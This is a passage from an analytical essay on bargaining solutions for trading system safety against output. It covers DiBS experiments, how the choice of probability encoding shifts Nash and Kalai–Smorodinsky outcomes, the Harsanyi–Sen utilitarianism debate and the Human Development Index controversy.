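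In their example with costs x² and (1 − x)², the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both move away from 1/2 when the first cost becomes x⁴. The DiBS solution stays at 1/2, because the first agent still pulls towards 0 with strength x and the second towards 1 with strength 1 − x. The example also proves that no procedure that uses only directions can find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in general, because changing the cost moves both solutions without changing the directions.

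If the mediator added the arrows without using the distances to weight them, the two arrows would cancel at every point between 0 and 1, and the procedure would stop wherever it started.

Gupta and colleagues prove that a resting point, where no small change of policy helps every party, exists if the costs are smooth and convex, the set of policies is convex, and all the efficient policies lie in its interior. To guarantee that the procedure reaches a resting point from any start, they also assume that each cost curves upwards by at least some minimum amount, that its gradient doesn't change too abruptly, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Changing the encoding can change whether a cost meets these conditions. But since the steps are the same under every encoding, it should be enough for one version of each party's cost to meet them.

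The update rule contains no disagreement point. In the small-failure example, if the number of tenfold cuts describes the policy, DiBS settles halfway between the parties' favourites, at 1.5 cuts and half the maximum output. If the fallback produced 60% of the maximum output, the operator would prefer the fallback. The mediator could first remove every policy that a party would reject, which leaves at most 1.2 cuts and moves the midpoint to 0.6. Removing those policies changes the safety party's favourite, so the solution depends on the extremes of the range, much as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does.

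In a simulation, Gupta and colleagues placed ten agents on a plane, each with preferences about its distance from the centre and from the other agents. They then squared the costs of half the agents, keeping the signs. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions changed completely and favoured those agents, while the DiBS solution stayed balanced. In another experiment, ten simulated investors shared a portfolio, and the mediator could only ask each investor which of two portfolios they preferred. The estimated directions, and so the final portfolios, became more accurate as the number of questions per investor at each step rose from 1 to 10,000. Portfolios with more stocks needed more questions.

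### Tests in multi-task learning

Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, applied DiBS to training one neural network on several tasks. Each task is a party whose cost is its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Losses for neural networks are rarely convex, so the earlier guarantee doesn't apply. They proved the weaker result that the procedure keeps returning arbitrarily close to some point where no small change helps every task.

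The first test of DiBS compared it with five other methods on two losses with deep, narrow valleys. Each method ran from several starting points, first with the original losses and then with the first loss L replaced by L⁴, keeping its sign. DiBS reached the same balanced solutions both times. The other five, including one based on Nash's solution, shifted visibly towards the first task after the change, and some no longer reached the frontier.

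The larger test used Meta-World MT10, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks by reinforcement learning. In each condition, the team transformed the reward r for one task. The reward for reaching became sign(r)·r⁴, the reward for opening a window became eʳ, and the reward for inserting a peg became (5 + r)⁴. The table gives the share of the ten tasks that the arm completed, averaged over ten training runs. FAMO is a method that concentrates on the task improving least.

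| Method | No change | Reaching | Window | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiBS | 89% | 85% | 92% | 70% |
| FAMO | 92% | 70% | 83% | 57% |
| Equal weights | 85% | 48% | 20% | 23% |
| Nash-based | 97% | failed | failed | failed |

With the ordinary rewards, the Nash-based method performed best of the seven that the team compared. With each of the three transformed rewards, its training became so unstable that the simulator stopped with errors, and DiBS performed best.

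DiBS still lost 19 percentage points on the peg condition, which is consistent with the invariance theorem. The team transformed the reward at each moment, whereas the robot tries to maximise the total over time. Rewards of 3 and 3 have a larger sum than rewards of 5 and 0, but a smaller sum once each reward is raised to the fourth power (162 against 625), so the transformation can reverse the ranking of two behaviours. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting changes in the losses may not preserve order. The same problem arises when a safety party takes logarithms before averaging instead of afterwards.

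The robot experiment also didn't test the distance weighting. For speed, the team used a version that takes a single step from the current network at each update and looks for each task's favourite only within a small radius. All the favourites are then equally far away, so the rule reduces to adding up unweighted direction vectors, the rule Gupta and colleagues had warned could stop at an unfair point. The results are good evidence for discarding the lengths of the gradients, but little evidence about whether weighting by distance is fair.

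A ten-step version that does use the distances gave mixed results on three standard benchmarks with unmodified losses. Performance was measured as the average change from training a separate network for each task. On indoor images, the ten-step version gained 4.7% and the Nash-based method gained 4.0%. On predicting molecular properties, it lost 67% and the best rival lost 69%. On street scenes, it lost 23% and the best rival lost 13%.

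### Distances depend on how one describes a policy

Gupta and colleagues measure distance between policies because all parties share the same set of policies, while each party's utility may be distorted in its own way. This prevents any party from changing the result by exaggerating its utility, but someone still has to decide which numbers describe a policy.

In the small-failure example, DiBS picks the midpoint between the safest and least safe policies. The next table shows where that midpoint lies when different numbers describe the same policies.

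| Number that describes the policy | Failure probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, q | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.90 |
| Margin | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.56 |
| Tenfold cuts, t | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 |
| Expected runs to first failure, 1/q | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.10 |

The failure probability varies by a factor of 250, compared with 61 for Nash's solution across the five encodings. Two engineers using the same invariant rule would get very different systems if one's control panel showed q and the other's showed t.

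Even when a policy has natural coordinates, such as a robot's position in a room, the units matter if the policy has two or more settings. Suppose a robot's speed v can be anything from 0 to 1 metre per second and its clearance from people c anything from 0 to 1 metre. The safety party's cost is v² + 4(1 − c)² and the operator's is 4(1 − v)² + c². If clearance is measured in metres, DiBS gives a speed of 0.80 m/s and a clearance of 0.80 m. In centimetres, differences in clearance dominate every distance, and DiBS gives a speed of 0.94 m/s and a clearance of only 0.50 m. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are the same in either unit, because changing the unit does not change the cost of any physical policy.

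The mediator could fix a set of coordinates before anyone knows who will benefit from them. This would at least prevent manipulation, but it wouldn't show that the coordinates were the right ones.

### What a ranking leaves out

Shapley thought the impossibility for two parties reflected something true about bargaining, in which people have to decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". An ordinal solution can't take into account how badly they want it. In the small-failure example, a safety party that cares equally about each failure and one that values each extra run of expected lifespan equally rank the policies identically. An ordinal solution must therefore give both the same outcome, whereas Nash's gives a failure probability of 1.6 × 10⁻³ for the first and 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the second.

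An engineer who adopts an ordinal solution to stay neutral has still decided that strength of preference should not count. This loses nothing if the two parties differ only because of their software, but if they differ in what they care about, they would probably want the agreement to reflect that.

One can measure strength of preference without picking an encoding by hand. One way is to ask a party about lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Another is to ask it to compare intensities directly, for example whether moving from policy A to policy B matters more than moving from B to C. Shapley gave axioms under which these comparisons determine a cardinal scale, and Qin and Shubik (2015) set out to reconcile them with the axioms for lotteries.

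Rankings can also carry this information if they cover enough options. Kıbrıs lists the preference-based version of Nash's solution by Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson among the approaches that recover ordinality. That version relies on each party's ranking of lotteries. A safety party that cares only whether a run meets the requirement ranks lotteries by the probability of meeting it, so its utility is again plain probability. The impossibility therefore applies to parties who can rank the policies but cannot rank gambles over them or describe trade-offs between them.

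## Whether choosing an encoding is a value choice

When two parties bargain over safety, somebody has to choose the scale on which safety counts. Often this will be an engineer who takes the number that the software reports and regards the step as technical. The argument that it is really a value choice has five premises:

1. A safety requirement establishes only that a higher satisfaction probability is better.
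2. Many encodings respect that ranking.
3. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select different policies under different encodings.
4. Neither the requirement nor a model of the world determines which encoding is right.
5. The policies differ in who bears the risk and who bears the cost.

If all five are true, whoever fixes the encoding settles part of the dispute.

The small-failure example illustrates the last premise. Under Nash's solution, switching from plain probability to the odds prevents most of the failures but also eliminates most of the operator's output. Failures harm users and bystanders, and lost output harms the operator and its customers, so the engineer's choice of encoding affects both groups whether or not the engineer intends it.

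The third premise has exceptions. In that example, switching from probability to log-probability makes almost no difference, so nobody has much reason to argue about it. An ordinally invariant solution would avoid the premise, but with two parties somebody would still have to choose something else, such as an agenda or a set of coordinates. Deciding to ignore how strongly the parties care is also a value judgement.

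Some requirements establish even less than the first premise assumes. If a regulator limits the failure probability and places no value on safety beyond that limit, the parties can choose the most productive policy within it without an encoding. The argument applies only where extra safety has some value.

### The appeal to expected utility

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. If a party maximises expected utility and cares only whether each run meets the requirement, its utility is the probability that a run meets it, so a full description of what the party cares about determines the encoding. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that a bargaining solution should use the party's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A long debate about utilitarianism concerns a similar question.

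In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a result now known as the Aggregation Theorem. It concerns an observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of society. If the observer and every member of society satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the observer prefers one lottery to another whenever every member does, then the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi took this to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

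Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but not Harsanyi's interpretation of it. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they also measure how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote Sen as saying that Harsanyi had established "only linearity". John Weymark went further in 1991, arguing that even the linearity has no significance. If we replace each person's utility with a non-linear increasing function of it, the observer's preferences stay the same but are no longer represented by a sum of utilities.

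Weymark's point carries over to bargaining. Multiplying the parties' gains in plain probability selects the same policy as maximising

(e^v − e^(v_d)) × g(p),

where v is ln p and v_d is its value at disagreement. An encoding therefore favours nobody until someone combines it with a formula. The engineer's choice matters because the formula is usually already fixed, as Nash's product or as Kalai–Smorodinsky's equal fractions.

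Sen's point needs more adapting because a single run has only two outcomes, so a measure of well-being and a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can differ only in zero and unit. They can differ in other ways when the outcome is the number of violations over a year. Suppose the first violation does 60% of the harm that two would do. A party that dislikes gambling may still be indifferent between one violation for certain and an even chance of none or two. One violation is then halfway between two and none on the party's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale, but only 40% of the way up on a scale of harm avoided. Harsanyi would use the first number, and Sen would ask why fairness should depend on the party's dislike of gambling.

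Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi by starting with an old-fashioned utilitarian, who ranks certain outcomes by total well-being, w₁ + w₂ + …, and has no theory of risk. They assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By the Aggregation Theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The two sums must rank certain outcomes identically, so one is an increasing function f of the other:

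f(w₁ + w₂ + …) = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂) + …

Here f₁ turns the first person's well-being into that person's weighted utility, f₂ does the same for the second person, and so on. If the outcomes are varied enough, this equation holds only when all these functions are straight lines with the same slope. Each person's well-being is then a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

The same reasoning raises a problem for the claim that ln p measures how well off a party is. Suppose two parties each care about their own requirement in a single run. One policy meets the requirements with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a second with 0.2 and 0.8, and a third meets each with probability 0.45. Adding log-probabilities ranks the third policy first, because the product of its probabilities is 0.20 and the others' is 0.16. But no weighted sum of plain probabilities can rank it first. Somebody who adds log-probabilities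 on society's behalf must therefore give up one of Harsanyi's conditions. That is a real drawback, but people who care about equality often reject those conditions anyway. Anyone who always follows Nash's solution must reject them too, because an arbitrator who maximises expected utility cannot always follow it.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. Greaves compares it to the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, the face area or the volume. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague word one of its possible precise meanings rather than confusing two quantities. Greaves considers three other ways to fix a scale: counting the levels of happiness between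 two states, measuring whatever happiness consists of in the brain, or dividing a good life into independent parts such as health and housing. Each relies on an assumption that is doubtful or not yet established.

"Ten times as safe" seems just as vague. Cutting the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 makes failures ten times rarer but raises the probability of success by less than 1%. Greaves concludes that the dispute with Sen and Weymark is only about words. That is plausible for Harsanyi's theorem, because the observer ranks outcomes the same way whatever we call the utilities. In bargaining, however, the formula is fixed, and changing the number we put into it changes the policy. So if Greaves is right about the vagueness, that supports the fourth premise.

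In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that a proposal by John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had ignored, but he still found the proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

How far the appeal to expected utility succeeds depends on what the bargaining solution is for. If it is meant to predict what rational people would agree to, their willingness to risk a breakdown is what matters, and for a one-run requirement that leads to using plain probability as the utility. An arbitrator who wants a fair division can also use plain probability, but has to argue that attitudes to gambles are the right basis for fairness.

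### Asking the parties

If the requirement doesn't determine an encoding, an arbitrator could ask the safety party how it values different improvements and use the answer. But the safety party wants a higher p whatever its true encoding is. By the direction theorem, a more convex encoding never hurts it under either solution, so it has reason to report an encoding more convex than its true one.

Economists call this a distortion game. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) explains that Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied two people dividing a single good under Nash's solution. Everybody knows that both want more of the good, so they can lie only about the shape of their utility functions. Crawford and Varian allowed only concave reports and found that each person does best to report a straight line whatever the other reports, which leads to an equal split. Joel Sobel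 studied several goods, where people can also lie about which combination they prefer, and the results are less complete.

The small-failure example fits Crawford and Varian's case. The good to be divided is the three tenfold cuts in failures. The safety party gets t of them and the operator keeps 3 − t. Suppose the safety party values every avoided failure equally, so its true utility is plain probability, which is concave in t. If the arbitrator accepts any report that is concave in t, the party should report −ln q, which is linear in t and so values every tenfold cut equally. It then gets a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 1.6 × 10⁻³.

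If the arbitrator instead accepts only reports that are concave in p, every safety party should report plain probability. Under either rule, all safety parties submit the same report, so the arbitrator learns nothing about them and the rule for acceptable reports determines the encoding.

Gómez also allows reports that aren't concave. If the reported utilities don't produce a convex feasible set, a fair coin decides which party gets everything. There are now many equilibria, meaning pairs of reports from which neither party gains by deviating alone. They can lead to any efficient agreement that both parties truly like at least as much as the coin toss. In the small-failure example, these agreements have failure probabilities from 5.0 × 10⁻³ down to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, a sixteenfold range. A party that can commit to its report first can choose the end of the range it prefers.

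*Rational Bargaining* describes a game that tests parties' reports. Each proposal consists of a policy and, for every party, a claim about what share of its greatest possible gain the policy gives it. When two proposals conflict, the parties take turns accepting or rejecting the one with the larger total claim. A party that rejects it gets a lottery in which the probability of choosing any policy it likes equals its claimed share, and the outcome is otherwise disagreement. Suppose a policy gives the safety party 84% of its greatest possible gain, but the proposal claims 90%. The party would rather have a 90% chance of its best policy, so it rejects the proposal and the exaggerated claim fails.

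This game leads to the policy with the largest sum of fractions, not to the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Hervé Moulin designed a similar procedure for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in 1984. Both procedures assume that the players know one another's utilities. That may be roughly true of a safety team and a product team in the same company, but it is unlikely to be true of the public, who usually don't take part and so can't reject anything.

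### When the unit carries information

Both solutions ignore the unit of each party's utility, and this property, called scale invariance, is also open to objection. *Rational Bargaining* gives the example of an item that one person values at $100 and another at $50. Giving it to the first person seems reasonable, but a scale-invariant solution must treat the case as if both valued the item at $50. If utilities stand for willingness to pay, the paper proposes dropping scale invariance and maximising the sum of utilities. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, also questions scale invariance when a welfare function is given from outside.

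For safety, the unit can represent how bad a failure is. Let a failure cost L times the value of one run at maximum output. In the small-failure example, the total value per run is

1 − t/3 − Lq,

which is largest at q = 1/(3L ln 10), or about 0.145/L. If a failure costs as much as 100 full-output runs, the best failure probability is 1.4 × 10⁻³. At 1,000 runs it is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and at 10,000 runs 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Nash's solution with plain probability gives 1.6 × 10⁻³ in all three cases.

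Scale invariance also has a moral defence. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes it as a principle of justice for people who divide a resource. On this view, your share should not depend on how much the other person is willing to pay for theirs, because you could then take advantage of someone whose willingness to pay is low. This is a good reason not to give a poor neighbourhood less protection because its residents would pay less for it, but it gives little reason to treat a robot that might break someone's arm like one that might scratch a wall.

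However, dropping the invariance doesn't make the choice of encoding more neutral, because somebody then has to choose the unit as well as the shape.

### Three things an encoding may express

People who argue about encodings may be arguing about different things, because an encoding can express a party's attitude to risk, how much worse some violations are than others, or an arbitrator's wish to give priority to whoever is worse off. Different people are entitled to decide each of these.

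A party's attitude to risk is for that party to decide, although the attitude matters only when there are more than two possible outcomes. If the safety party is a team acting on behalf of others, it should use the risk attitude of the people exposed to the risk, not its own.

Severity is partly a factual matter, since engineers can use incident records and tests to estimate what kinds of failure remain after each improvement. But deciding how much worse a broken arm is than a scratched wall requires a value judgment, and the people who might be injured have a strong claim to a say in it.

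The arbitrator, or whoever gave the arbitrator authority, should decide whether to give priority to the worse-off. Any such priority has to apply to both parties alike and belongs in the formula rather than in one party's encoding. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a concave encoding such as log-probability can lower p and never raises it. An arbitrator who chose log-probability to help a poorly protected safety party, because it gives extra weight to improvements from a low level, could therefore leave that party less protected.

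The formulas themselves differ in how much priority they give to the party with the smaller fraction of its greatest gain. In the small-failure example with plain probability, maximising the sum of the two parties' fractions gives the operator 72% of its greatest gain and the safety party 86%. Maximising the product, as Nash does, raises the operator's fraction to 74%, and making the fractions equal, as Kalai and Smorodinsky do, raises it to 78%.

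But which party is worse off depends on the encoding. At the policy that Nash's solution selects here, the operator gets 74% of its greatest gain. The safety party gets 84% of its greatest gain measured by probability, which makes the operator worse off, but only 26% measured by log-odds, so an arbitrator using log-odds would conclude that the safety party needs the help. The arbitrator therefore can't choose an encoding by giving priority to the worse-off party, because finding out who is worse off already requires an encoding.

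Suppose an engineer insists that every extra nine of reliability should count equally. One way to find out why is to ask whether evidence that the remaining failures are no worse than the earlier ones would change the engineer's mind. If it would, the engineer was thinking about severity. If not, the engineer may be thinking about how long the system lasts before its first failure, and the party should then say what a longer lifespan is worth to it.

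### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) has already been through a dispute of this kind. Published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), it combines life expectancy, education and income into one score for each country. Until 2010 the index was the ordinary average of three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with income in logarithms. In 2010 the UNDP switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, so that a high score on one dimension could no longer fully make up for a low score on another.

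The geometric mean ranks countries just as Nash's product would if the three dimensions were parties and the bottom of each scale were the disagreement point. From the formula one can work out how much extra income per person makes up for the loss of one year of life expectancy. For small changes, this is

y ln(y/y₀)/(ℓ − ℓ₀),

where y is income per person, ℓ is life expectancy, and y₀ and ℓ₀ are the lowest values on each scale. The top line is the fear of ruin of a party with logarithmic utility, p ln(p/d), with income in place of probability. The bottom line is the fear of ruin of a party whose utility is life expectancy itself.

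If a country's income is only slightly above y₀, the logarithm is close to zero, and so is the value of a year of life. For example, with income 8% above y₀ and life expectancy 27 years above ℓ₀, a year is worth 0.3% of annual income. Halving y₀ would make the year worth ten times as much, although nothing about the country would have changed.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated these values from the UNDP's data for 2008. An extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3% of the country's average income, and $5.51 in Liberia. In the richest countries it was worth about $9,000. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, while the highest average income was only 460 times the lowest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would raise its HDI.

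Most of the fall in these values for poor countries came from the switch to the geometric mean, although Ravallion notes that different end points for the scales would have made the fall smaller. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) also found that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic return. The values already differed between rich and poor countries before the switch, by 70 to one according to *The First Law of Development Stats* (NYU DRI, 2010), a blog post from a development institute at New York University.

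Francisco Rodríguez of the UNDP replied in NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that the index is neither a utility function nor a social welfare function, so its trade-offs don't represent the value of a life. Rodríguez argued that it measures capabilities, or what people are able to do and be, and that the large figures for rich countries show only that extra income there adds very little to capabilities. In a passage that Pelican Web reprinted, Rodríguez also complained that the critics had offered no alternative principles, and calculated that the new formula lowered Africa's average score from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average.

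Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found the defence inconsistent because the UNDP had changed the formula out of dislike for the old trade-offs, so it could hardly claim that trade-offs were irrelevant. Ravallion also pointed to Satya Chakravarty's index as an alternative that avoids perfect substitution with less extreme results. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* argues that although Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, the HDI ranks countries more sensibly.

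The critics also disagree about what a year of life should be worth. According to *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, the economist Sudhir Anand objected to the geometric mean on the grounds that an extra year of life should be worth the same in rich and poor countries. Fleurbaey (2019), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replied that an index can reward balanced development without undermining the priority of lives in poor countries.

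Rodríguez has a point, since an index that only describes countries doesn't have to prescribe trade-offs. An engineer could similarly defend log-odds as only a way of reporting reliability, and that defence is good as long as nobody uses them to choose a policy. It fails once the log-odds go into a bargaining solution, because they then help determine how much output to give up for safety. Ravallion also observed that the UNDP's reports had never explicitly discussed the trade-offs in their index. Readers had been able to see the formula for years, but the argument became much sharper when someone converted its trade-offs into dollars.

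### Practical remedies

The parties could agree on an encoding before anyone knows the frontier. This would stop an arbitrator from trying several encodings and keeping the one that produces a favoured policy. The parties still wouldn't be impartial, because they already know that under Nash's solution the odds suit the safety party best and log-probability suits it worst, whatever the frontier turns out to be. The agreement would also have to set any upper limit on p and allow for changes if engineers later discover that the remaining failures are more serious than they thought.

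Asking the parties to compare concrete improvements is more informative than asking them to choose a function. In the small-failure example, an arbitrator could ask how much cutting the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is worth compared with cutting it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The middle column of the next table gives the answer each encoding implies. The last column gives the output given up to avoid one more failure at the policy Nash's solution selects, measured in runs at maximum output.

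| Encoding | Value of the first cut ÷ value of the second | Cost of avoiding one more failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10 | 88 runs |
| Log-probability | 10 | 88 runs |
| Margin | 1.2 | 360 runs |
| Log-odds | 1.0 | 460 runs |
| Odds | 0.1 | 5,300 runs |

One question is therefore enough to distinguish most of the encodings. The wording probably matters, because "one more nine" makes the two cuts sound equal, while "90 fewer failures in 10,000 runs" and "9 fewer" make the first sound much larger. The arbitrator should describe each cut both ways and ask the party to reconcile its answers. A question about a lottery provides another check. A party that says the two cuts are equally valuable should be almost indifferent between the policy at t = 1.5 and a coin toss between the safest and least safe policies, even though the coin toss fails 16 times as often. If the party clearly prefers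 the policy at t = 1.5, log-odds don't describe its preferences over lotteries. A party can still exaggerate deliberately, but these checks make it harder to do so consistently.

The parties can also publish the outcome under several encodings. If the policies are nearly the same, as they are for probability and log-probability here, the parties can stop arguing. If the policies differ, a list of failure probabilities alone won't help most readers choose between them. The output given up to avoid one more failure is easier to judge, and it plays the same role as Ravallion's dollars per year of life. It also equals the loss per failure at which the agreed policy would maximise total value. Someone with no opinion about log-odds may well have an opinion about whether preventing an injury is worth the output of 88 runs or 5,300.

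Ravallion (2011) similarly argued that if the UNDP believed economic growth was the overwhelming priority for Zimbabwe, it should argue for that openly instead of letting it follow from how it combined the parts of an index. Likewise, a developer who chooses the odds could have to defend giving up 5,300 runs' output to avoid one more failure, and one who chooses plain probability could have to explain to the people at risk why the limit is 88 runs' output.
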